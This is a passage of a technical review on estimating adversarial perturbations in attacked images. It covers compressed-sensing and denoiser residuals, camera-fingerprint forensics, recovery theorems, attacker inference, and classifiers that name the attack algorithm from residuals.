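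x_cs = Dχ

δ_cs = x' − x_cs

The subtraction uses the whole attacked image, including the pixels that the sample left out.

### Full sampling clips every coefficient

The effect of λ is easiest to see when the sample includes every pixel and D is orthonormal. ISTA then reaches the solution in one pass. It takes the attacked image's coefficient, c + d, where c again comes from the clean image and d from the perturbation, and moves it towards zero by λ. The residual gets whatever this removes:

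- If c + d is between −λ and λ, the residual coefficient is c + d.
- If c + d is above λ, the residual coefficient is λ.
- If c + d is below −λ, the residual coefficient is −λ.

In other words, each residual coefficient is the attacked coefficient clipped to ±λ. The values below are illustrations with λ = 10.

| Clean coefficient c | Perturbation d | Reconstruction | Residual | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
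| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | exact |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | perturbation plus leakage |
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 10 | slightly too small |
| 200 | 4 | 194 | 10 | no information |
| 200 | −4 | 186 | 10 | no information |

When the clean coefficient is 0, clipping leaves a perturbation of 4 unchanged in the residual, but when the clean coefficient is 200, the residual is 10 whether the attacker added 4, subtracted 4 or did nothing. JPEG also loses the perturbation in large coefficients, but it leaves a remainder that varies like noise. Clipping instead leaves a value of fixed size with the sign of the photograph's coefficient, so the photograph's strongest patterns reappear faintly in the residual.

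Clipping does better than JPEG in the second row, where JPEG's residual has the wrong sign. Clipping leaves a residual of 7, which is too large but contains the whole perturbation.

The choice of λ involves much the same trade-off as JPEG quality. If the perturbation is again ±8 levels with random signs and the image is blank, the residual would preserve about 79% of the perturbation's coefficients exactly at λ = 10, and nearly all at λ = 25. But if the image is a grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with 5,000 coefficients well above both thresholds, each of those coefficients adds λ² to the residual's energy. The total is about 0.5 million at λ = 10 and 3.1 million at λ = 25. The perturbation's own energy is 3.2 million, so at λ = 25 the photograph contributes about as much energy to the residual as the perturbation does.

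The clipping limit set by a given λ depends on the exact formula. Chou and colleagues leave out the ½ in front of the misfit, which halves the limit to λ/2. Nicholson and Emanuele print the misfit with neither the ½ nor the square, although Tao and colleagues' formula has both. Taken literally, the printed version would clip at λ times the ℓ2 norm of the whole residual, so the limit would differ from image to image. Nicholson and Emanuele also do not report λ or k/n, so readers cannot tell from their paper how much of a perturbation their compressed-sensing residuals could hold.

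### What missing pixels add

The algorithm has to guess the value of any pixel outside the sample. Because the reconstruction never used that pixel's value, the residual contains the attacker's whole change to it, and clipping does not limit the residual. But the guess can easily be off by more than the perturbation. Suppose the attacker added 8 levels to a pixel on a thin branch, and the guess from the surrounding sky is 12 levels brighter than the clean branch. The residual is then 8 − 12 = −4, which has the wrong sign. In a clear sky, where the guess might be off by only 1 level, the same change would leave a residual between 7 and 9.

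The guess also depends on what the attacker did to the neighbouring pixels. If the perturbation raises a large square by 8 levels, the sampled pixels inside the square are brighter too, and they raise the guesses for the missing ones. Much of the increase then ends up in the reconstruction instead of the residual. Fine, irregular perturbations are harder to predict from neighbouring pixels, so more of them remains in the residual.

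Lowering k/n keeps more of the perturbation out of the fit but leaves more pixels to guess. Errors are often larger at the missing pixels, so the random sample can show up in the residual as speckle, which an observer could mistake for the perturbation. An investigator can check for this by repeating the reconstruction with a new random sample, because speckle from the sampling will move. Averaging the residuals from several samples should reduce the speckle, but it cannot remove image content that leaks into all of them, such as fine fabric texture that the dictionary describes poorly.

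### Classical denoisers

Denoising offers other ways to rebuild the image, each with its own assumption about clean photographs. In *Image Denoising Methods. A New Nonlocal Principle*, Buades, Coll and Morel (2010) compared these methods mainly by their residuals, which they called "method noise" and defined as an image minus its denoised version. They computed it for each denoiser on ordinary photographs. Ideally it would look like pure static, and any recognisable outline meant that the denoiser was removing part of the picture.

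Some leakage between the image and the residual is hard to avoid. Many classical denoising methods assume that the image is smooth, at least in patches, and that the noise fluctuates rapidly. But fine texture fluctuates as rapidly as noise does, and random noise also has smooth components.

Total variation denoising is based on the assumption that a photograph consists of objects with smooth interiors and clean boundaries. It minimises the data misfit plus a penalty on the total amount of rise and fall in brightness. In a single row of pixels, a rise from 50 to 150 adds the same penalty whether it is abrupt or gradual, so the method can keep sharp edges. Rapid fluctuations incur a large penalty because every rise and fall adds to the total.

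Suppose the denoiser minimises half the squared misfit plus 10 times the total variation. If an attacker raises one pixel in a long flat row by 8 levels, the denoiser removes the change completely and the residual is 8. If the attacker raises 20 neighbouring pixels by the same amount, the denoiser lowers them by only about 1 level, so the residual contains only a small part of the attack. Total variation is therefore a poor choice for estimating the Square attack's larger squares.

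Buades and colleagues proved that the residual of total variation denoising is proportional to the curvature of the lines of equal brightness in the denoised image. Straight edges have no curvature, so the residual should contain corners and small details but not straight edges. On real photographs, however, the method changed most structures and details, and it preserved even straight edges poorly.

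Wavelet thresholding assumes that a few large wavelet coefficients describe the photograph and that noise is spread thinly over all the coefficients. Soft thresholding shrinks the coefficients as ISTA does, so its residual is again the attacked coefficients clipped to ± the threshold, but for wavelets instead of cosines. Hard thresholding sets small coefficients to zero and leaves large ones unchanged. A clean coefficient of 200 then leaves 0 in the residual instead of 10, which removes the ghost, but the perturbation in that coefficient is still lost.

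Weak coefficients near edges also fall below the threshold, so the residual still shows edges and fine detail. Denoising shifted copies of the image and averaging the results makes these traces much fainter. For noise with a standard deviation of σ, Buades and colleagues recommend a threshold of 3σ for hard thresholding and 1.5σ for soft thresholding. With σ = 8, these are 24 and 12 grey levels. The theoretical threshold for a 224-by-224 image with the same noise is about 37, but they found that such high thresholds remove too much of the picture.

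### Denoisers that compare patches

Non-local means, which Buades and colleagues introduced, assumes that similar patterns recur within a photograph. For every pixel, it compares the surrounding window, typically 7 by 7 pixels in a grey image, with other windows nearby. It then replaces the pixel with a weighted average of the pixels at the centres of these windows, giving the most weight to those whose windows are most similar.

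If 50 windows match equally well and the perturbation has independent random signs of ±8 levels, about 1.1 levels remain in the average and the rest goes into the residual. If the attack adds the same pattern to all 50 windows, the average keeps it and the residual contains almost none of it. A detail with no match elsewhere, such as the glint in an eye, gets nearly all of its weight from itself, so the residual there is close to zero and contains almost no leakage or perturbation.

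The denoiser must find matching windows in an image that the attacker has already changed. Random noise raises the expected difference between any two windows by the same amount, so the closest matches tend to remain the closest. An adversarial perturbation depends on the image, so it may change some differences more than others and alter which windows match best.

BM3D (block-matching and 3D filtering) combines this idea with thresholding. It stacks similar blocks, transforms the whole stack and shrinks the weak coefficients. It then returns the blocks to their places and averages them where they overlap. A further pass applies a Wiener filter, which reduces each coefficient according to how much of it is likely to be noise. Buades and colleagues thought BM3D was probably the best-performing denoiser at the time.

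BM3D relies on similar blocks sharing their fine detail, which makes a stack of them sparser than the blocks are separately. If 16 blocks each have a texture coefficient of 5 and the threshold is 15, thresholding the blocks separately would remove the texture. An orthonormal transform of the stack combines the 16 coefficients into one coefficient of 20, which survives. Stacking doesn't enlarge the coefficients of a perturbation with random signs, so most of it goes into the residual, together with faint detail that only one block has. But if the perturbation repeats from block to block, stacking enlarges its coefficients as much as the texture's, and it stays in the reconstruction.

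Buades and colleagues also tested the denoisers, except BM3D, on photographs with added random noise. The next table converts the denoisers' mean square errors into percentages of the noise's energy. A perfect residual would score 0%, and guessing no noise would score 100%. The wavelet method is hard thresholding averaged over shifts.

| Photograph | Noise, in grey levels | Total variation | Wavelets | Non-local means |
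| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat | 8 | 61% | 44% | 36% |
| Airplane | 20 | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Barbara | 25 | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| Wall | 35 | 59% | 58% | 5% |

Non-local means had the lowest error on every image, and by far the lowest on the wall, where the pattern repeats. Its residuals on ordinary photographs also looked the most like pure noise. The noise added to the boat image is the closest in size to an attack at ε = 8/255, and even non-local means left an error of 4.8 levels there. An adversarial perturbation could be harder to estimate than this noise, because it can follow the structure of the photograph.

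### Identifying cameras from residuals

Forensic analysts were subtracting denoised photographs from the originals long before adversarial examples became a research topic. According to *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024), the first computational method for identifying a camera this way dates from 2005. The method relies on small differences in sensitivity between a sensor's pixels, a pattern called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU). Under the same light, one pixel might record 101 where its neighbour records 100, and it does so in every photograph.

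*Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025) describes the conventional procedure for identifying which camera took a photograph. An analyst collects many photographs from one camera, takes a denoising residual from each, and averages the residuals to get the camera's reference fingerprint. To test a new photograph, the analyst takes its residual and measures how strongly it correlates with each candidate camera's fingerprint.

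The method became standard for use in court after a study of 1,053,580 Flickr photographs from about 6,896 cameras. A later study of more than 33,000 Flickr photographs raised doubts about whether the method can tell apart cameras of the same model. For the Fujifilm X-T30, it correctly rejected only 0.8% of photographs from other cameras of that model. Averaging residuals keeps whatever they have in common, including any traces that all cameras of a model share.

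A fingerprint can also mislead because other people can compute it. In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen consider someone who frames a camera's owner by estimating the camera's fingerprint from a set of its photographs and adding it to a picture from another camera, and they developed methods for detecting this. An analyst who tried to link attacked images through a shared perturbation would face the same problem, since anyone who recovers that perturbation can add it to new images.

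### Averaging over many images

Averaging residuals reveals a camera's sensor pattern because the pattern stays the same while the photographs change. Suppose the pattern contributes 1 grey level to each residual and image leakage contributes 5. If the leakage is independent from photograph to photograph, averaging 100 residuals reduces it to 0.5 and leaves the pattern at 1.

The same calculation applies to a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a classifier on many images. An investigator with enough images carrying this perturbation could recover much more of it by averaging their residuals than from any single residual. Averaging works only if the perturbation is aligned across the images. Brown and colleagues' patch is universal, but if its position, size or angle varies, averaging without first aligning the patches would blur it.

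Averaging residuals from more images does not remove every error. If the reconstruction always keeps the low frequencies of a universal perturbation, they are missing from every residual and therefore from the average. Leakage from the photographs can also survive averaging. The flat-tone coefficient of a photograph is normally large and positive, so soft thresholding leaves +λ in nearly every residual. An investigator can estimate this shared leakage by averaging the residuals of similar unattacked photographs, and then subtract it.

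FGSM, PGD and most other attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, so averaging over images doesn't help. If the perturbations are unrelated and each has a size of 8 levels, their average over 100 images is about 0.8 levels. Leakage of 5 levels shrinks by the same factor, to 0.5, so the perturbation is no easier to see. The average also doesn't describe the perturbation in any individual image.

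A single residual may still help identify the source if it has recognisable features. The 2025 camera study tried this by extracting a residual from each photograph and training a classifier on its features, without building a reference fingerprint for each camera. Nicholson and Emanuele likewise trained their network on separate residuals from many attacked images. Such a classifier can learn what an attack's different perturbations have in common, such as their typical size or texture, but it does not make the estimate of δ in any particular image more accurate.

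## What can be proved about recovering a perturbation

The attacked image alone does not determine δ. The same pixels could also be an untouched photograph, since the pairs (x, δ) and (x + δ, 0) have the same sum. Any proof that a method recovers δ must therefore assume some difference between photographs and perturbations.

### Guessing zero as a benchmark

Suppose that, for an observed image x', both x' − δ and x' + δ are plausible clean photographs. The perturbation could then be either δ or −δ. If δ has ℓ2 norm η, these are 2η apart, so any estimate is at least η away from one of them. An estimate of zero is exactly η away from both, so no method has a smaller worst-case error over these two possibilities than assuming the image is unchanged.

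The error in δ̂ equals the error in the reconstruction, so a theorem that bounds one also bounds the other. If the bound is larger than η, the theorem doesn't show that the residual is better than no estimate.

Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025) studied what can be recovered when the signal could be anything and an attacker changes up to q measurements by any amount, in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*. In one of their examples, the five measurements are s, t, s + t, s and t. If someone falsifies any one of them, the other four are enough to work out s and t. They proved that the only information certain to survive is what an observer could still calculate whichever 2q measurements were deleted. The number is 2q because two competing explanations of the data can each treat a different set of q measurements as false.

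By this rule, little about a photograph can be recovered with certainty, because it records each pixel only once. If the attacker may change a single pixel, q is 1, and deleting any two pixels loses both of their values. The investigator therefore knows that all the pixels but one are right, but can't be certain of any particular pixel's value, or of any total or average. Without repeated measurements, the redundancy has to come from an assumption about photographs, such as that a few wave patterns can describe them.

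### A few changed pixels

That assumption works best against ℓ0 attacks, which change only a few pixels. In 2018, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, considered an image that k frequency coefficients describe almost completely and an attacker who changes t pixels by any amount. Their method, iterative hard thresholding, keeps two running estimates, one of the image and one of the perturbation. Both start at zero, and each round updates them from the previous round's values:

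1. Subtract the estimated perturbation from the attacked image, transform the result into frequencies, and keep the k largest coefficients. These are the new image estimate.
2. Subtract the estimated image from the attacked image and keep the t largest differences. These are the new perturbation estimate.

The second step sets all but t pixels of a residual to zero, which removes most of the image leakage.

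The separation works because a change concentrated in a few pixels is spread out in frequency, and vice versa. In a 32-by-32 image, a single pixel that is 100 levels too bright changes each Fourier coefficient by only about 3, while a photograph's main coefficients can be in the hundreds. Conversely, a single Fourier coefficient of 320 changes each pixel by at most 10 levels. The two become harder to separate as k and t grow, because many wave patterns together can approximate a bright pixel, and all 1,024 can reproduce it exactly.

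Dhaliwal and Hambrook noticed that the main theorem in the 2018 paper had lost a condition that its proof needs, namely that t can be at most a constant times n/k. They restored it and worked out the constants. Their own guarantee for the algorithm requires

√27 · √(ckt/n) < 1

where n is the number of pixels and c depends on the transform. No entry of the transform's matrix may have a square larger than c/n, which gives c = 1 for the Fourier transform. With n = 1,024, the product k·t must then stay below 1,024/27, or about 38. An image with 12 coefficients can tolerate three changed pixels. If the image needs 40 coefficients, the theorem does not cover even one.

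The two-dimensional cosine transform has a c of nearly 4, which lowers the limit from 38 to about 9.5. The limit is higher for larger pictures, but they also need more coefficients. For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels and c = 1, the limit is about 1,858, so the theorem does not cover a photograph with 5,000 significant coefficients, even before an attack. A sticker covering 5% of that picture changes about 2,500 pixels, which breaks the condition even for k = 1. FGSM and PGD change nearly every pixel, so they exceed the limit by even more.

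When the condition holds and the image has exactly k coefficients, the two estimates converge to the true image and perturbation, however large the changes are. Real photographs have a tail of weaker coefficients, and the proof bounds the error in the estimated perturbation by τ times the tail's ℓ2 size. For n = 1,024, k = 12, t = 2 and c = 1, the formula gives τ ≈ 9.7. Two pixels can change by at most 255 levels each, so the perturbation's ℓ2 size is at most 361. The error bound is below that maximum only if the 12 coefficients describe the picture to within about 1.2 levels per pixel, which is plausible for a simple graphic but not for most photographs.

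Dhaliwal and Hambrook also proved a version that lets k·t go up to n/8, or 128 in the example. Its error bound is at least twice the size of the perturbation, so it can't guarantee a better estimate than guessing zero.

These limits are sufficient but not necessary, and the method can work far beyond them. Bafna and colleagues tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, both 28 by 28 pixels, with k set to 40 and 35. In one experiment, changing 30 pixels cut a classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the correction raised it to 83.1%. In that experiment k·t was at least 1,050, while the theoretical limit was 29 even with c = 1. The classifier had been trained on images reduced to k coefficients, so it did not need the remaining coefficients.

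The error bound is also loose in practice. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Dhaliwal and Hambrook changed an average of about 1.5 pixels in CIFAR-10 images. Recovery was good, with an average error of 0.27 in the image coefficients, but their theorem allowed an error of 17.34. That bound was useless here because changing one or two pixels produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of at most about 1.4.

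### Perturbations spread over the whole image

Most attacks that produce faint, noise-like perturbations limit the perturbation's ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. Dhaliwal and Hambrook analysed basis pursuit for ℓ2 perturbations no larger than η. Among the images within a distance η of the attacked image, basis pursuit finds the one whose coefficients have the smallest ℓ1 norm. They proved that if the clean image has exactly k non-zero coefficients, the reconstruction is within 6η of it.

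Guessing that the perturbation is zero gives an error of at most η. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 224-by-224 greyscale image by 8 levels, η is 1,792. The zero guess then has a root-mean-square error of 8 levels per pixel, while the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 48. The theorem therefore does not show that the residual contains any information about the attack.

Sparsity does not improve the bound in this case. The reconstruction and the clean image are both within η of the attacked image, the first by design and the second by assumption, so they are within 2η of each other. This bound is a third of the theorem's and holds for every photograph, sparse or not.

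An upper bound of 6η rules out larger errors, but the usual error could still be a small fraction of η, so the bound doesn't prove that recovery fails. In the denoising tests by Buades and colleagues, for example, non-local means removed random noise with errors well below the size of the noise, even though no theorem of this kind guaranteed it.

No proof could bring the bound below η for all sparse images and all ℓ2 perturbations, because an attacker can use patterns already in the photograph. Suppose the attacked image has a coefficient of 210 for some wave. The clean value could have been 200 with an attack of +10, or 220 with an attack of −10. Both clean images are equally sparse, so no estimate can be closer than 10 to both perturbations. Bafna and colleagues likewise point out that no algorithm can guarantee a good solution for ℓ∞ perturbations in their setting. Ordinary attacks follow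 the victim model's gradient and aren't designed to imitate the image's patterns, so a residual can still be informative about them.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook's experiment with ℓ2 noise gives little evidence about faint attacks. On CIFAR-10, the noise had an average size of 32.03, and the recovery error was 17.45, about 54% of that. A completely white 32-by-32 colour channel has an ℓ2 size of only 32 on the same scale. When the noise is as strong as the picture, even a blank reconstruction would leave a residual that is largely noise.

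For ℓ∞ attacks, they instead used the Dantzig selector, which limits the largest frequency coefficient of the difference between the attacked image and the reconstruction. Its error bound is 6√k·η₂, where η₂ is the largest coefficient the perturbation may have. If each pixel of a grey 224-by-224 image were randomly changed by ±8 levels, the largest of the perturbation's 50,176 coefficients would be around 37. With k = 5,000, the bound is about 15,700, nearly nine times the perturbation's ℓ2 size of 1,792.

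An attacker who concentrates the perturbation in one pattern can make η₂ much larger, up to √n times the pixel budget. Dhaliwal and Hambrook therefore also required each reconstructed pixel to be within ε of the attacked one. That keeps it within 2ε of its clean value, which limits visible damage. At ε = 8/255, this bound allows the estimated perturbation to be off by up to 16 levels per pixel, whereas guessing that the perturbation is zero would be off by at most 8.

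All of this assumes that someone has already chosen the right recovery method, which depends on the attack's norm. Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021) tried to remove that requirement in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*. Their algorithm gives each of four recovery methods a score based on how much of the image it leaves unexplained. It then picks methods at random in proportion to their scores, so it picks more successful methods more often. The procedure therefore depends less on knowledge of the attack, but its four methods still reflect a short list of expected attack types.

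Gupta and colleagues' bound for ℓ∞ perturbations, which they measure in frequency coefficients, grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The ℓ2 size of a perturbation that changes N coefficients equally also grows in proportion to √N, so whether the bound is useful depends on its constant factor, which they leave unspecified. The example of 200 and 220 shows that this constant cannot be less than 1.

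### Robust width

Peck and Goossens (2024), in *Robust width*, used a more recent result that also covers images that are only approximately sparse. They keep a random selection of the attacked image's frequencies and look for the sparsest image that agrees with them to within ε, which here is an ℓ2 budget. Robust width is a property of the measurement, Φ, and has two parameters, α and ρ:

if ‖Φu‖₂ ≤ α‖u‖₂, then ‖u‖₂ < ρ‖u‖♯

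The norm ‖u‖♯ is the sum of the absolute values of u's coefficients in the chosen dictionary. It is large relative to the ℓ2 norm when representing u takes many dictionary patterns. The property means that the measurement operator Φ can drastically shrink an image only if that image is far from sparse.

Given this property, a theorem by Cahill and Mixon bounds the reconstruction error by

2ε/α + 4ρE(x)

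where E(x), the sparsity defect, is the distance from the photograph to the nearest image that is sparse enough. For a perfectly sparse photograph, only 2ε/α remains. Peck and Goossens observe that a denoiser that returns its input unchanged already has an error of at most ε, so an improvement requires α > 2. Their result for random Fourier measurements covers only α < 1/3, which makes the bound larger than 6ε.

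Better measurements of the same kind would not solve the problem. Φ never increases an image's ℓ₂ norm, so if α is 1 or more, every image satisfies ‖Φu‖₂ ≤ α‖u‖₂. One such image is a single pattern of strength 1 from an orthonormal dictionary, for which both norms equal 1. The property would then require ρ > 1, but the theorem applies only when ρ is 1/4 or less. A useful guarantee would need a different proof or different assumptions. Peck and Goossens leave open whether the constants can be improved.

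The aim was to protect the classifier's label. If a classifier keeps its label under every change smaller than τ, and the reconstruction error is below τ, the reconstructed image gets the same label as the original. With τ = 100, a perturbation of size 20 and a reconstruction error of 90, the label is correct, but the residual is off by 4.5 times the size of the perturbation. The classifier would also have withstood the original attack without reconstruction, since 20 is below τ.

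In practice the defence did much better than the theory suggests. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and an attacker with full access, the best model still classified about 53% of images correctly. This is evidence that the reconstruction helps classifiers, but the test scored only labels, so the accuracy of the residual is unknown.

### A dictionary of attacks

The theorems so far assume a structure for the photograph and nothing about the perturbation except its size or its number of pixels. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, gave the perturbation a structure too. They wrote the attacked image as

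x' = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ

The columns of Dₛ are training images, grouped into one block per class. The columns of Dₐ are perturbations made by attacking training images, grouped into one block per pair of class and attack type. The three attack types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, where an ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. A face dataset with 38 people therefore has 38 image blocks and 114 attack blocks.

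A real attacked image should need only one image block and one attack block. Trying every combination would be slow, so the method minimises the sum of the blocks' ℓ2 norms:

Σᵢ ‖cₛ[i]‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ ‖cₐ[i][j]‖₂

subject to the two parts adding up to x'. This penalty tends to set whole blocks to zero, much as the ℓ1 norm does with single coefficients. In practice, Thaker and colleagues allow a small mismatch with x', since no face is an exact combination of other photographs.

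The explanation for why perturbations of training images should describe the perturbation of a new image relies on ReLU networks, which set negative intermediate values to zero. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each one. For images in the same region, the loss gradients are all combinations of a fixed set of directions. If the region contains suitable training images, their gradients can be combined to match the gradient of a new image there. Thaker and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect such training images because training can produce large linear regions.

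The argument fits ℓ2 attacks best, since a one-step ℓ2 attack is the gradient rescaled. FGSM uses the gradient's signs instead, and the signs of a sum of gradients may not be a linear combination of the individual gradients' signs. For example, the gradients (2, −1) and (−1, 2) add up to (1, 1), whose signs are also (1, 1), but no linear combination of the original sign patterns, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), equals (1, 1). The dictionary may therefore be only an approximation for ℓ∞ attacks.

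Once the method has found the right blocks, whether the perturbation is unique depends on the directions in which clean images and perturbations can lie. Suppose that clean two-pixel images always lie along (1, 0) and perturbations along (1, 1). The attacked image (5, 2) can then only be the sum of a clean image (3, 0) and a perturbation (2, 2). If perturbations also lay along (1, 0), any division of the first pixel's value between the image and the perturbation would fit. Thaker and colleagues therefore require the image block and the attack block to share no directions for the method to identify both. If the blocks overlap, the method may still be able to identify the image's class.

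A small angle between the images and the perturbations also makes the estimate sensitive to errors. If perturbations lie along (1, 0.1), the attacked image (5, 0.2) implies a perturbation of (2, 0.2). An error of 0.1 in the second pixel would change this to (3, 0.3). The recovery theorems assume that images and attacks fit their dictionaries exactly, so they don't establish how much such errors matter.

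The method finds the correct blocks for every image of a given class and attack type exactly when the best explanation using those blocks always has a smaller penalty than the best one using only wrong blocks. This is hard to check directly, so Thaker and colleagues derived a sufficient geometric condition. No direction in the subspace spanned by the correct blocks can be far from all of their columns, and every other column must lie at a larger angle to that subspace. A second theorem requires the angle condition only at a limited set of points, so it is easier to meet.

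They tested the method on Extended Yale B faces and MNIST digits. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Recovered label" is the class of the best-fitting image block, and "denoised" is the victim network's accuracy on the reconstructed image.

| Images | PGD attack | Victim network | Recovered label | Denoised | Attack type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | ℓ∞ | 15.1 | 97 | 93 | 52 |
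| Faces | ℓ2 | 4.2 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Faces | ℓ1 | 53.7 | 96 | 93 | 39 |
| Digits | ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| Digits | ℓ2 | 44.1 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 46 |
| Digits | ℓ1 | 42.0 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 36.6 |

The method recovered the label well but was much less reliable at identifying the attack type. For ℓ1 attacks, it did barely better than the 33% expected from random guessing. Faces are a favourable case because photographs of one person under different lighting lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, as the theory assumes.

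On the faces, removing the attack dictionary lowered the average accuracy of the recovered label from 96.3% to 70.3%, and the share of denoised images that the victim network classified correctly from 91% to 2.3%. This suggests that modelling the perturbation explicitly helps to keep it out of the reconstruction. However, the scores cover only labels and attack types, not how close the recovered perturbations were to the true ones.

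The improved method is not attack-agnostic, because an investigator needs the victim model, training images and a list of likely attacks to build Dₐ. Thaker and colleagues also tried three attacks on MNIST that were not in the dictionary: MIM, a version of iterated FGSM with momentum, and the ℓ2 attacks CW and DDN. The method identified the correct norm 65.7% of the time on average. All three attacks share a norm with an attack in the dictionary, so this tests new algorithms within known families. Against CW and DDN, the simpler method without an attack dictionary was slightly better at recovering the label.

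Ordinary photographs fit the linear image model, Dₛcₛ, less well than faces do. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) calls linear subspaces unrealistic for complex data and replaces Dₛcₛ with G(z), where G is a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to turn a short code, z, into an image. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the code and adjusting the attack coefficients. It keeps the attack dictionary, so it still depends on known attacks.

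Thaker and colleagues proved that, without a sparsity penalty, the two estimates converge to the true code and the true attack coefficients, and the squared error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. The main assumption is a local error bound, which requires the gradient of the misfit to stay large in proportion to the distance from the true solution. If another pair of image and perturbation fitted x' equally well, the gradient would be zero there too, so the proof assumes that the algorithm never reaches such a pair. They found some networks that satisfied the condition in experiments, but left a theoretical check for particular kinds of network to future work.

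### From the perturbation to the attacker

Even if δ is known exactly, many different attackers could have produced it. Choi and colleagues proved this for linear models by fixing any two of an attacker's knowledge, capability and objective and choosing the third to match δ.

For example, suppose the attack changed two inputs by 2 and 1. The attacker may have believed that the first input has twice as much influence on the model and found both equally easy to change. Or they may have believed that both have the same influence but found the second harder to change, because a squared change to it used twice as much of the budget. Both attackers would choose (2, 1) as the best use of their budget. The proof is weaker in one respect when the attacker's knowledge and goal are fixed. It sets the attacker's limits so that every attack using the full budget is equally good, so the observed attack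 is only one of many optimal choices.

More examples don't help much with a linear model, because the best attack is often the same for every input. In a polynomial model, which also uses squares and products of the inputs, the gradient changes with the input, so each attack can provide new information about the attacker.

Choi and colleagues tested this with SHERLOC, a method that searches for the attacker whose optimal attacks are closest to the observed ones. They separately scored how well the inferred attacker reproduces the attacks (reconstruction) and how close it is to the real attacker (recovery). A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the starting guess, and a negative score is worse than that guess. Reconstruction scored at least 0.95 on all the artificial datasets below, but recovery varied widely.

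| Inputs | Model | Capability | Objective | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | linear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 12 | linear | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 16 | linear | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | polynomial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.34 |
| 12 | polynomial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46–0.50 |
| 16 | polynomial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64–0.72 |

For the linear capability scores, SHERLOC also received the shape of the attacker's limits and had to find only their orientation. Even so, recovery was close to zero with 16 inputs. With polynomial models, SHERLOC recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost perfectly, but still had difficulty recovering the attacker's knowledge. With 12 inputs, increasing the observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised the knowledge score only from 0.46–0.48 to 0.49–0.50.

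Recovery was harder on real data. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 inputs, capability recovery scored −11.7 for a linear model and −4.4 for a polynomial one, so the inferred limits were much further from the truth than the starting guess. On a dataset of pen-written digits, the polynomial model scored 0.19–0.49 for capability and 0.87–0.95 for the objective.

An incorrectly inferred attacker could still be useful for defence. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the inferred attacker and compared the improvement with that from training against the real one. Inferring the attacker's knowledge gave 89–100% of the improvement, including 95–97% for a linear model of the pen-written digits, where the recovery score was near zero. Inferring the attacker's objective gave 72–105%, while a control with no observed attacks achieved 15–20%. But the possible improvements were mostly small.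 For the pen-written digits, even perfect knowledge of the attacker raised the probability given to the correct label by only 0.02 to 0.065.

These experiments used linear and polynomial models with at most 32 inputs, while even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. SHERLOC also needs the clean inputs and the general mathematical form of the attacker. An investigator who has only a residual knows neither, and would have to use an estimate δ̂ that may contain image leakage as large as the attack.

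## Naming the attack from JPEG and compressed-sensing residuals

Identifying the algorithm that made a perturbation is easier than identifying who used it, and it does not require the clean image. Nicholson and Emanuele trained networks to identify the algorithm from residuals. They did not know beforehand whether this was possible, because no classifier could tell PGD from Square if both produced nearly the same perturbation with the same budget and victim model. They therefore started with the true perturbations, then replaced them with residuals from JPEG and compressed sensing.

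### The 17-class experiment

The photographs came from Imagenette, a ten-class selection from the much larger ImageNet collection. The victim model was an undefended ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with weights from training on all of ImageNet. Nicholson and Emanuele attacked it in five ways:

- FGSM, the ℓ∞ version of PGD, and Square, each with ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Square had 10,000 queries to the model.
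- The ℓ2 version of PGD, with budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.
- Brown and colleagues' universal patch, which has no budget.

Each combination of attack and budget is one class, for a total of 17 including the patch. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

They kept only the attacks that fooled the victim, which left 124,156 images for training and 52,283 for testing, made from separate sets of photographs. The paper gives 5,750 to 6,700 training images per class, but even 17 classes of 6,700 would total only 113,900. The test total is also slightly too high for the stated class sizes. The mismatch should not affect the comparison between inputs, since every type of input came from the same attacked images, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the class sizes.

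The attack classifier was a separate ResNet50, trained from random weights four times on each type of input. A tenth of the training images were held back to decide when to stop training. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation over the four runs. The last column is for a larger test with four more ℓ2 budgets.

| Input to the classifier | 17 classes | 21 classes |
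| --- | --- | --- |
| True perturbation | 99.4 ± 0.15 | 97.18 ± 1.96 |
| JPEG residual, quality 75 | 85.05 ± 0.83 | 72.11 ± 1.65 |
| JPEG residual, quality 25 | 84.49 ± 1.46 | – |
| Compressed-sensing residual | 55.39 ± 1.87 | – |
| Attacked image | 54.84 ± 15.62 | – |
| Random guess | 5.9 | 4.8 |

The perturbations from these five attacks differ enough for a network to recognise both the algorithm and the budget almost every time, as the first row shows. Given JPEG residuals instead of the true perturbation, the network still got about 85% right.

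### Small budgets and ℓ2 attacks

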